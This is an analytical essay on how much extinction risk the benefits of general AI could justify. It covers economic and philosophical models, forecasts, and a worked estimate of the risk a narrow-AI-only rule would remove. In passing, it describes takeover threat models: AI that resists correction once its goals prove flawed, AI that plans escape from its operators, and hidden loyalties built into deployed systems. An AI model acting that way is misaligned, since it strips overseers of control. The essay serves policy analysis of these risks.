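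The same paper estimates how much a country should spend on making AI safer if development goes ahead. In 10 million simulations, with a one-time risk between 0% and 2% and no weight on future generations, the best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. These amounts look too high given the paper's price of life. In the baseline of the March 2025 draft, spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That spends about 1.6 years of GDP to remove a third of a percentage point of risk, which is worth about 0.4 years of GDP at the paper's price. The conversion above uses only the price, so this problem doesn't affect it.

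### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question and find far lower limits. They compare transformative AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, with a world in which AI never takes over key decisions and growth stays at 1.75% a year. That world is close to a narrow-only one, so their limits need little adjustment for f. In their preferred case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and well-behaved AI raises growth to 30% a year. A planner should then go ahead only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. The limit is about 45% with log utility and 0.001% at γ = 2.

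They also drop Jones's assumption that the danger ends once people survive the launch. An AI that starts out with good goals might resist correction when those goals turn out to be flawed, and cause extinction decades later. A planner with the same preferences would accept a 1.2% chance of extinction fifty years after the takeover, since people would enjoy the growth in the meantime. The planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the yearly danger kept rising with consumption, the planner would never go ahead.

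The gap between 0.28% and Jones's figures comes almost entirely from the value of life today in each model. Growiec and Prettner set utility at zero when consumption falls to the minimum needed to survive. Their results imply that average consumption now is about 47,000 times that minimum, which would mean a person could survive on roughly a dollar a year. At γ = 1.5, people would then already have 99.5% of the highest utility that money can buy, and a year of life would be worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in US policy. If their baseline used 6 with everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16%.

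Jones's calibration has the opposite fault. At γ = 2, his function assigns zero utility to consuming a seventh of the US average, about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less, and the function implies that death would be no loss to them. Putting the zero at $500 a year while still matching the American value of life would require a γ of about 1.14, which raises the cut-off for income alone from 4.9% to about 23%. Estimates of γ from people's behaviour are mostly above 1, but they come from choices among ordinary incomes, and nobody has observed a choice between an ordinary income and one fifty times as large. The results for γ = 2 are therefore a cautious reading of the evidence, and income alone would justify a 20% risk only if the utility function is close to logarithmic.

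### Objections to the set-up

Many people think that a 10% chance of everyone dying is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones's model treats them as equal because each person faces a 10% chance of death either way, though he acknowledges that an aversion to extinction itself could lower his cut-offs. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, give a formal basis for the view that extinction is worse. A family or a nation can replace its dead through births, but it cannot recover from extinction. In their model, a family line of constant size discounts the future only for the risk of extinction, not for individual deaths.

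This matters most for the high cut-offs. If births fell enough to keep the population the same as lifespans grew, halving mortality would add nothing to the value of such a family line, and the 29% would fall back to 4.9%. One reply is that people do not see themselves only as members of a family line. Growiec and Prettner show that a purely selfish person sees no difference between dying alone and dying with everyone else, and such a person would value the extra century highly.

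Even if utility has a ceiling, AI may raise it by inventing goods that no amount of money can buy now. The *Extension for EAs* notes that someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because many medicines, foods and machines did not exist then. If AI raised the ceiling at γ = 2 from 7 to 8 at once, and the ceiling without AI stayed at 7, the cut-off for income alone would rise from 4.9% to 17%. But the model already counts part of this gain as lower mortality, and ordinary research would also raise the ceiling, though more slowly.

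Another objection in the essay is that the simple model has no growth once the AI is off. Adding 2% growth and spreading the risk over time shortens the best running time from 37 years to 15 in the case where these changes matter most. The cut-offs for the single gamble already assume 2% growth without AI, so they don't have this problem.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, criticise models that treat a halt in technological progress as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, faster progress may lower the total risk by producing the means to control them sooner. The risk from existing technologies belongs in q in the break-even formula, but Jones's cut-offs set q to zero. A world that faces a 2% risk without general AI should accept more risk from general AI than a world that faces none.

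*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes work of this kind for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with people's, would harm them. That objection is about p. The cut-offs are the levels of risk the gains can justify, and they stay the same whether the true risk is 1% or 50%. Someone who expects even a misaligned AI to leave people unharmed should compare a lower p with the same cut-offs.

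The assumption that the risk is fixed affects the decision. Jones writes that it may be best to delay until safety work can reduce the risk no further, and only then to apply calculations like his. Gan (2026) models a laboratory whose safety research steadily reduces the hazard in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. If waiting makes AI safer, a temporary restriction can be worthwhile even when the present risk is below the cut-off.

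## Whether to count only people now alive or future generations too

Jones's model gives some weight to people not yet born, since its discounting allows for births. Philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight they should get. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of existing people count, so extinction is bad because it would kill eight billion of them. On an impersonal view, extinction is also bad because it would prevent future lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked out what the impersonal view implies for technology in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), and did the same for the person-affecting view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). The two answers differ by a factor of millions on the value of a year's delay.

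### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The 2026 paper begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, he supposes, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

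(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom likens the launch to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a world without superintelligence is not a safe alternative for any of them.

If general AI added only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proved untreatable, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%.

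This simple version counts the thousandth extra year of life as much as the first. Bostrom points out that few people would stake their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, so his later versions value each additional year less than the one before. Under the curve he takes from health economics, a person would accept up to about a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life. Applying the same curve to the simple model lowers the 97% limit to about 93% and the 33% limit to about 26%.

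### Whether narrow medicine could replace general AI

Value in the break-even formula can be measured in years of life, with V₀ at 40 and VG at either 60 or 1,400. Suppose that narrow medical tools alone raised remaining life from 40 years to 50. If general AI would have given 60 years, the narrow tools deliver half of the gain, and the break-even risk falls from 33% to 17%. If general AI would have given 1,400 years, they deliver less than 1% of the gain, and the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 96%. In that case, narrow tools would have to give people 1,260 years to lower the break-even risk to 10%.

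So for anyone who expects general AI to cure ageing, the limit depends mainly on how likely narrow AI is to cure it too. If narrow tools had a 50% chance of matching general AI's 1,400 years and otherwise added no years, the limit would be 49%. At a 90% chance, it would be about 10%.

Bostrom accepts that an anti-ageing breakthrough could come from less advanced AI, or from medicine without AI, and that it could justify a much longer wait. He expects clinical trials and distribution to slow such a breakthrough, and thinks it is more plausible if general AI is decades away. Critics complained that he modelled the breakthrough's effect without estimating its probability, although the acceptable risk depends on that probability.

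In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) is more pessimistic about narrow tools. He predicts that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease, because medical progress relies on the rest of the economy. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which also needed industries such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He thinks general agents would speed up technology the most, and that the abilities that let them do so also make them dangerous.

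His argument gives stronger reasons to think narrow tools would be slower than to think they would fail. If general AI cured ageing at once and narrow medicine took 20 years longer, the limit in Bostrom's model would be 38%. Even that is probably too high, because the model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, or about 200 million people. About 170,000 people actually die each day, or 62 million a year. At that rate, about 85% of people now alive would live to see the narrow cure, and the limit would be about 14%. A narrow-only rule can therefore pass the person-affecting test at fairly modest risks, but only if specialised medicine would eventually cure ageing and would not take many decades longer.

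### What changes if future people count

*Astronomical Waste* starts by estimating how many people could ever live. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

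Bostrom concluded from these numbers that utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, should focus on minimising existential risk rather than on speed. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1% of that future, which would justify a delay of 10 million years even if the future lasted only a billion years.

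Whether future people count greatly affects how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk to be worthwhile. Suppose the launch risk is 10%. If only existing people count, and a successful launch would give them 1,400 years of life, the delay has to lower the risk by about 0.6 percentage points to make up for the people who die in the meantime. If all future people count, about a ten-millionth of a percentage point is enough, because the delay is measured against the lifetime of galaxies rather than a human lifetime.

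The impersonal view does not support every narrow-only rule, though. If humanity could never reach the stars without general AI, a permanent ban would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition. A temporary ban could become permanent, a danger he lists in the 2026 paper. On the impersonal view, a ban that lowered the total risk from 10% to 5% would do more harm than good if it had more than about a 5% chance of becoming permanent.

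People who hold the impersonal view would not wait until the risk was zero either, since other disasters could end humanity in the meantime. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Barnett questions whether the argument from *Astronomical Waste* applies to AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing behind, but AI systems that killed everyone could go on to build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement, terrible for eight billion people but not an astronomical loss. The usual answer is that such a civilisation might have no conscious experience, and so no moral value. Barnett thinks this answer gives biology a special status without justification.

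Hendrycks (2026) warns in *Suicidal Compassion* that utilitarians at AI companies who value AI successors might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of blissful AIs.

But a partial discount for replacement changes little. If an AI civilisation were worth 90% as much as a human one, a 10% risk of extinction would count as a 1% risk, and removing it would still justify a delay of 10 million years. To reject this conclusion, one has to think that the AI civilisation would be almost exactly as good, or that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Barnett makes the second argument too, noting that nobody would accept a devastating war today because of calculated benefits over the next billion years. But the long-term effects of extinction are easier to predict than those of a war, since an extinct species stays extinct. His stronger point is that a delay has to make the eventual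 outcome safer. If it only postpones the danger, p and q are nearly equal, and the delay is unjustified on either view.

### The dispute over the 2026 paper

Bostrom writes in the 2026 paper that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He also offers a slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to general AI and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. Some readers took the paper as a recommendation. Clark (2026) summarised it in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, under the headline that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it".

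In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects to this ambiguity. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies, but Häggström thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and leave the impersonal analysis for later.

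Häggström mainly objects that the paper leaves out most of what people want. It counts their years and quality of life, but not their hopes for those who come after them. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of dying in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but other critics pointed out that societies give little priority to radical life extension, which would be odd if most people badly wanted it.

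Häggström also objects that nobody has consented to a launch. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but a launch would expose everyone to the risk at once. He would want the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom holds that one can work out what a choice would do for people without deciding who should make it, just as a doctor can explain the odds to a patient.

Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom notes that the probability of extinction could be replaced by the expected fraction of the population that dies at launch. A critic pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years, gives an average of 42 years each. That is more than the 40 years people have now, so the deal comes out ahead in the model. A gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years comes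 out ahead by the same amount. Yet almost everyone would call the first deal monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse still, because the 3% who survive the first deal could have descendants.

Bostrom replied that he does not consider a 97% risk acceptable, and that the figure is only the point at which life expectancy stops rising under the model's assumptions. He added that killing people at random may be morally different from letting a technology develop, even if the numbers match, and that the massacre would leave people with very unequal lives. These are good reasons not to judge a massacre by adding up years of life, but they also weaken the case for judging the gamble that way. Using a lower risk doesn't remove the problem, since under the model killing 10% of humanity to give everyone else 1,400 years would also be the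 better choice. The impersonal sum has a similar flaw, because the eight billion people alive today count for almost nothing next to 10²³ future people.

Bostrom discusses people's concern for others. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers, and he concludes that the two roughly cancel out. This argument covers only people already alive. In the discussion that followed, he agreed that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis. He also said that he sees the person-affecting view as one part of a more plausible view that combines several, not as his overall position.

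### The defence of speed

Defenders of the paper's approach say its critics ignore the deaths that delay would cause. Barnett estimates that a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths that faster medical progress might have prevented. That seems high, since about 620 million people would die in ten years at 170,000 deaths a day, and general AI would not prevent all of those deaths from its first day.

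He would accept a one-year delay that lowered the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. A simple count of lives gives the same answers. One percentage point of extinction risk equals about 82 million expected deaths, so a one-year delay must lower the risk by about 0.75 points to break even, and a ten-year delay by about 7.5.

The same arithmetic can support caution even if only people now alive count. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, calculates that lowering the risk by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. About the same number of people die of ordinary causes every seven weeks. Work that makes AI safer without slowing it down is therefore valuable whether or not future generations count. If they don't, a delay that achieves the same reduction must be short to be worthwhile.

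Counting deaths in this way assumes that general AI would save nearly everyone who is about to die and give them as long a life as everyone else. If it added only a few years to each life, people who died during the delay would lose only those years, while extinction would take 40 years from the average person, so the case for speed would be much weaker.

### What ordinary policy counts, and mixed views

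Governments do not follow either view consistently. The value of a statistical life counts only people now alive. Public spending goes mostly to current citizens, and borrowing passes some of the cost to later ones. But governments also make climate plans that run for decades and require nuclear waste to stay contained for centuries. Bostrom argued in the debate over his paper that government policy is closer to serving existing citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. One of his critics replied that any politician would still be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive went on to lead a happy life. Both seem right, which suggests that ordinary policy places substantial but limited value on humanity's survival.

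A simple extension of Bostrom's model can include the value people place on humanity's survival. Suppose each person values it as much as K extra years of their own life. Keeping AI narrow, with no residual risk, then gives them their remaining years plus K. Going ahead gives them the longer life plus K if it succeeds, and nothing if it fails. The table shows the highest risk at which going ahead is the better choice.

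| Value of humanity's survival (K) | General AI gives 1,400 years | General AI gives 60 years | General AI gives 60 years, narrow tools 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97% | 33% | 17% |
| 40 years | 94% | 20% | 10% |
| 400 years | 76% | 4% | 2% |

When general AI offers a modest gain in lifespan, a moderate concern for humanity's survival greatly reduces the acceptable risk. When it offers 1,400 years, K would have to be about 12,000 years to reduce the acceptable risk to 10%. People who expect to live that long only with general AI will therefore accept large risks unless they care far more about posterity than about themselves.

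The table compares launching now with never launching. A temporary rule looks better on a view that counts both people now alive and future generations, because people lose years of life by waiting but the value of humanity's survival does not fall. At the current death rate, someone willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations could accept a delay of about 13 years.

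A mixed view is a real compromise only if it caps the total weight of the future, as K does, or gives each view a fixed share of the decision. Giving each future person a small weight is not enough, because there could be so many of them. At a weight of one trillionth each, 10²³ future people would still count for more than ten times as much as everyone now alive. Bostrom mentions a "moral parliament", in which delegates for different moral views bargain with each other. Delegates for future generations would hardly mind a delay of ten or twenty years but would care a great deal about small changes in risk, while delegates for the living would object to every year of delay. They could probably agree on a restriction with a fixed end, provided that each year of waiting made the launch much safer.

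## How much catastrophic risk a narrow-only rule would remove

Whichever people count, a restriction earns credit only for the danger it removes. That is p − q, not p, and rearranging the break-even formula shows how large it has to be. Staying narrow has the higher expected value when

p − q > (1 − q) × (1 − VN/VG)

The right-hand side is roughly the share of value lost under the rule. In the running example, the rule has to remove about 15 percentage points of risk if narrow AI delivers half of general AI's gain, and about 3 if it delivers nine-tenths. In the first case, someone who expects the rule to cut the risk from 30% to 25% should oppose it, while someone who expects it to cut the risk from 16% to zero should support it.

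### Which routes the rule would close

The rule's supporters worry most about loss of control. An AI system that plans, acts on its own and understands its situation could pursue goals nobody intended and resist attempts to stop it. Narrow systems can fail disastrously too, but a protein model cannot plan an escape or outwit its operators. If everyone complied, a narrow-only rule would prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control.

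Misuse is a separate danger, in which a general assistant follows the instructions of a user who wants to cause harm. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), one general model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. A strict rule would withdraw these assistants, but nobody can recall the copies of open models that people have already downloaded, so the rule would reduce the risk of misuse without quite eliminating it. A freeze that left current models in service would reduce it less.

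A narrow-only rule would do little to reduce the risk from misuse of specialised tools, because it allows those tools. A strict version would reduce the risk in one way, by removing general agents, which can now operate specialised biological software for people who lack the training to use it.

A narrow-only rule would also leave much of the danger from war in place. Targeting software and drone swarms can run entirely on narrow AI. Bostrom warns that specialised AI could spread the means to make bioweapons, enable vast numbers of autonomous drones and raise the stakes between rival states enough to trigger a major war. A rule that everyone trusted would ease the race for superintelligence, which is one reason states might fight, but accusations of cheating could themselves start a conflict.

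The last route is a seizure of power by a small group. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys them alone, developers could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then deploy, or a few people could gain sole access to superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design. All three depend on AI much more advanced than the systems of 2025, and the report focuses on AI that surpasses top human experts. A narrow-only rule would therefore block the most extreme versions. It would still allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the report notes that past coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives one example of catastrophe without an AI takeover in which very powerful tool AI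 makes a totalitarian state permanently stable.

### What forecasters expect

The most useful current estimates are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026. The institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities:

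| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures for 2100 happen to match the running example, with p at 10% and q at 2%, but they are only rough stand-ins. The slow scenario describes AI in 2030 and doesn't rule out general AI in 2045, so a lasting rule might remove part of the 2%. But the scenario also doesn't include anyone evading a ban, which could add risk.

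The scenarios differ in speed as well as in the kind of AI. Forecasters on both sides of the debate wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. A rule that held general AI back for ten years and then let it arrive just as abruptly would not remove that part of the risk.

Half of the eight-point gap between the scenarios arises after 2050. A rule that lapsed in 2050 would therefore achieve only about half of the risk reduction, unless the delay had made general AI safer.

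The survey's definition of catastrophe is also broader than the extinction-like outcome in the break-even formula. If the catastrophe left survivors a world worth 50 on the scale where VG is 100, narrow AI would need to deliver 86% of general AI's gain to justify the rule, instead of 73%.

All these forecasts are conditional on a scenario, and the probability of the rapid scenario is unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which launched the expert panel in 2025, reports a figure of 23%, but panellists were predicting what share of their fellow panellists would later choose that scenario as the best match for events, not how likely it was.

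Estimates of p have long varied widely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an older project with 22 participants, in which the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. In the running example, a 20% risk justifies the rule if narrow AI delivers more than about 39% of the gain. At 0.12%, narrow AI would have to deliver more than 99.6%, even if the rule removed all the risk.

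MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts about 24 risks, and they judged 18 of them to have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. These figures can't stand in for p, because an outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed a million people, caused $100 billion in damage or destroyed democratic norms. Adding the figures up would also count overlapping disasters several times. The survey is more informative about which risks would persist, since the experts gave five of them more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with practical, cost-effective safeguards in place. These include the centralisation of power and the category of weapons and cyberattacks, both of which a narrow-only rule would only partly address.

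Neither the panel nor the MIT survey asked experts to divide the danger between general and narrow AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a classification that sorts AI catastrophes by whether they involve narrow, "young" or "mature" AI, but any split of p between the five routes is still guesswork.

### Specialised biological models

Biology is the clearest case of a danger that would remain under the rule, because the kind of narrow system that could replace some of general AI's medical benefits could also help someone do harm. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, found that available specialised tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, which would probably cause only local harm. The tools had limited ability to predict how changes to a pathogen would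 affect the disease it causes, because data were scarce and the biology was complex. None could design a new virus from scratch.

That last finding quickly became outdated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers used a biological model to generate a significantly modified virus. The virus infects bacteria, so it was no threat to people, but the National Academies had said that models able to predictably generate new viruses should prompt a new risk assessment. They recommended this "if-then" monitoring because nobody could predict which abilities would appear.

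The committee's other main point was that a design on a computer harms nobody until someone produces it, and physical production is still a serious barrier. This is a reason to rate the risk from specialised biological tools well below the risk that the most capable general AI might pose. However, automated laboratories could lower the barrier, and a narrow-only rule would probably permit them.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 AI-enabled biological tools for their 2025 index and examined 57 of the most advanced. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 of the 57 received a "Red" rating for high concern, and another 15 warranted case-by-case follow-up. More than 60% of the tools in the highest category were open source, and developers in 76 countries had built the full set, according to Zakaria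 (2026) in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*. The ratings measure potential for misuse, so they do not give a probability of catastrophe.

The index does show why rules written for general AI would miss these tools. Many need only modest computing power, so a limit on training operations or a count of high-end chips would not catch them. Once a developer publishes a tool, nobody can withdraw it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In the United States, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* finds no single federal law that covers biosafety and biosecurity, and oversight depends on a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance.

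A narrow-only rule could even increase biological risk. If it pushed money and researchers from general AI into specialised biology AI, dangerous tools might improve faster. Better tools would also help defenders detect outbreaks and develop vaccines, so the rule could raise or lower the risk overall.

Governments could reduce the danger with separate measures. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a RAND plan that would give legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive datasets and make the materials for a weapon harder to obtain. The plan's lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Tiered access would slow some research, which lowers f a little, but it could also lower q. It would be useful even if general AI went ahead, so only part of its benefit should count in favour of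 a narrow-only rule.

### Cyberattacks and weapons

In cybersecurity, the same ability often helps defenders repair software flaws and attackers exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a US government competition in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. An AI system that specialised in finding flaws would remain legal under most definitions of narrow AI.

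General agents help attackers more by linking the steps of an attack. One AI company reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. A strict rule would take such agents off the market, though attackers could keep running open models on their own machines.

In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from about $21 billion in 2025 to $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow, and to $70 billion if it is rapid. About two-thirds of the losses in the rapid scenario would therefore occur even with slow progress. Cybercrime is far less severe than extinction, and an attack on power or water systems would probably leave most people alive. Still, the comparison suggests that restricting general AI would only moderately reduce the risk of catastrophe from cyberattacks.

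Military systems get less attention in AI governance. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in China, acknowledges the dangers of military AI in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) but leaves it out of its analysis. A rule that forbade only general AI would still allow autonomous drones and narrow systems that recommend targets. Part of the danger is speed, since commanders who have minutes to respond may act on a machine's mistake, and restricting general AI would not give them more time.

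### How general AI could return under the rule

Developers might join narrow systems into a general one, which could reopen even the routes that the rule would close. The World Internet Conference report finds that AI's gains increasingly come from combining models with tools and the environments they work in. A regulator who inspected each model separately could approve a coding system, a search system and a chemistry system without noticing that another program was assigning work among them. If that program could take on any task and decide which system to use at each step, the whole would be general AI even though most of its parts were narrow. Such a program is hard to build without a general model, so combinations of truly narrow systems would probably be less capable than the AI the rule forbids.

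A capable general tool is much easier to turn into an agent than a narrow one. A developer can write software that feeds the model's answers back to it as new instructions and lets it use a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outside testers have used such software to draw stronger hacking abilities from some models than pre-release tests had found. This is a particular problem for Aguirre's version of the policy, which would permit very capable general systems under human control. In *Keep the Future Human*, he accepts that AI with two of his three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability) carries more risk and needs major efforts to manage. A user who adds autonomy to a system that already has the other two has built what Aguirre wants to forbid. A malicious person could also do the planning themselves and leave the difficult technical steps to the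 tool.

Secret projects are the most serious form of leakage because they could bring back the whole risk of losing control. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could fail. Work could move underground or to less careful states, and a national security exemption could shift it into military programmes with less public oversight. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that general AI would advance explosively once it ended. In the extreme case, ordinary computers would become powerful enough to run dangerous systems, and inspectors could not find them all. Rivals who never join the agreement pose the same danger, since they could build general AI openly.

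How much risk a narrow-only rule removes depends partly on how long it must last. A rule with about a 0.17% chance of a serious breach each year has a 95% chance of lasting thirty years without one. If the yearly chance is 0.74%, that falls to 80%, and at 2.3% it falls to 50%.

Unclear definitions could also let general systems through. Zakaria warns that the boundaries between specialised biological tools, broader biology models and general AI are blurring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already counts some biology models as general-purpose because people can adapt them to many tasks within the field. The rule would keep both the medical benefits and the dangers of these models if regulators classified them as narrow, and lose both if regulators classified them as general, so the choice of definition changes f and q together.

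### A worked example

The table divides a total risk of 10% among the five routes. All the inputs are illustrative. Each route's figure is the chance that it causes the first catastrophe, so the figures can be added. The third column gives the share of each risk that the rule would remove if everyone complied. Enforcement is the fraction of that reduction the rule achieves in practice. An enforcement figure of 80% could mean, for example, that the rule has a 20% chance of collapsing entirely.

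| Route | Risk if general AI goes ahead | Share removed with full compliance | Risk left at 50% enforcement | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 6% | 100% | 3.00% | 1.20% | 0.30% |
| Misuse of general assistants | 1% | 80% | 0.60% | 0.36% | 0.24% |
| Misuse of specialised tools | 1% | 20% | 0.90% | 0.84% | 0.81% |
| War and military AI | 1% | 40% | 0.80% | 0.68% | 0.62% |
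| Seizure of power | 1% | 60% | 0.70% | 0.52% | 0.43% |
| **Total** | **p = 10%** | **80%** | **q = 6.0%** | **q = 3.6%** | **q = 2.4%** |

With full compliance, the remaining risk, q, would be 2%, as in the running example. At 50% enforcement it would be 6%, half of it from loss of control. At 95%, most of the remaining risk would come from specialised tools and military AI, so stricter policing of general AI would reduce it only slightly. Further reductions would have to come from other measures, such as controls on biological data.

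The next table applies the break-even formula, with VG at 100 and V₀ at 70. The last column shows how much of general AI's gain narrow AI must deliver for the rule to be the better choice when p is 10%.

| Enforcement | Risk removed (p − q) | Break-even risk if f = 0.5 | Break-even risk if f = 0.9 | Lowest f that justifies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0 points | 16.7% | 4.9% | 0.73 |
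| 95% | 7.6 points | 17.0% | 5.3% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 6.4 points | 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 4.0 points | 20.1% | 8.8% | 0.86 |

If narrow AI delivers half of the gain, the rule isn't worthwhile at any level of enforcement, because it needs to remove about 15 points of risk and even full compliance removes only 8. If narrow AI delivers nine-tenths, the rule is worthwhile even at 50% enforcement. Enforcement changes the result only between these cases. If narrow AI delivers four-fifths (f = 0.8), the rule is worthwhile at 80% enforcement but not at 50%.

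The result also depends on how large the benefits of general AI would be. If its only benefit were extra income, V₀ would be about 95, using Jones's figures for a risk aversion of 2. The break-even risk would then be 8.4% even with f at 0.5 and enforcement at 50%, and the rule would pass.

How the risk is split between the routes matters almost as much as enforcement. Suppose loss of control accounts for only 3 of the 10 points, misuse of general assistants and misuse of specialised tools for 2 each, and the other two routes for 1.5 each. If the rule still removed the same share of each route's risk, q at 95% enforcement would be 3.8% instead of 2.4%. Someone who worries mainly about war or engineered pandemics therefore has less reason to support a narrow-only rule than someone who worries mainly about losing control of AI, even if they agree on p.

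A freeze that kept current assistants in service would also leave more risk. If it removed 30% of the risk from misuse of general assistants instead of 80%, q at 95% enforcement would rise to 2.9%. That would lower expected value by about 0.4 to 0.5 points, close to the 0.4 points people would lose if a strict rule took the assistants away. The second figure leaves out much of the assistants' value to employers, so on these inputs the freeze is probably better than the strict rule.

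Weak enforcement could be worse than the table suggests, because the table assumes that a rule wouldn't make the remaining general AI projects more dangerous. Secret projects might skip safety tests and hide their failures. If 50% enforcement halved the number of projects but made the remaining ones twice as dangerous, the risk of losing control would stay at 6% and q would be 9%. The rule would then remove only one percentage point of risk, and narrow AI would have to deliver about 96% of general AI's gain to justify the rule. If the remaining projects were more than about 2.3 times as dangerous, the rule would increase the total risk.

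## Other catastrophic risks during a delay

The five routes in the worked example cover only catastrophes involving AI. Postponing general AI also prolongs the world's exposure to nuclear weapons, pandemics and other dangers that a safe general AI might have reduced. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire.

### Risks that grow with time and risks of a single step

A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous situation. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 if there is no way to deflect the asteroid. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from moving to a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. The launch of general AI is the usual example. Postponing it by ten years adds ten years of exposure to nuclear war, but the launch becomes safer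 only if people use the time to make it so.

AI can pose both step risks and state risks. In Gan's model, a laboratory takes a step risk each time it advances to a stronger system, and a state risk for every month it operates its existing systems. Pausing development stops only the step risk, which is one reason a freeze that keeps today's AI in service leaves some danger.

### Only the removable hazard counts

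Suppose people can launch general AI now or in 20 years. In both cases they will eventually live with whatever yearly hazard remains after it arrives. Waiting means 20 more years at the earlier hazard, so it multiplies their chance of survival by

e^(−20 × (hazard before − hazard after))

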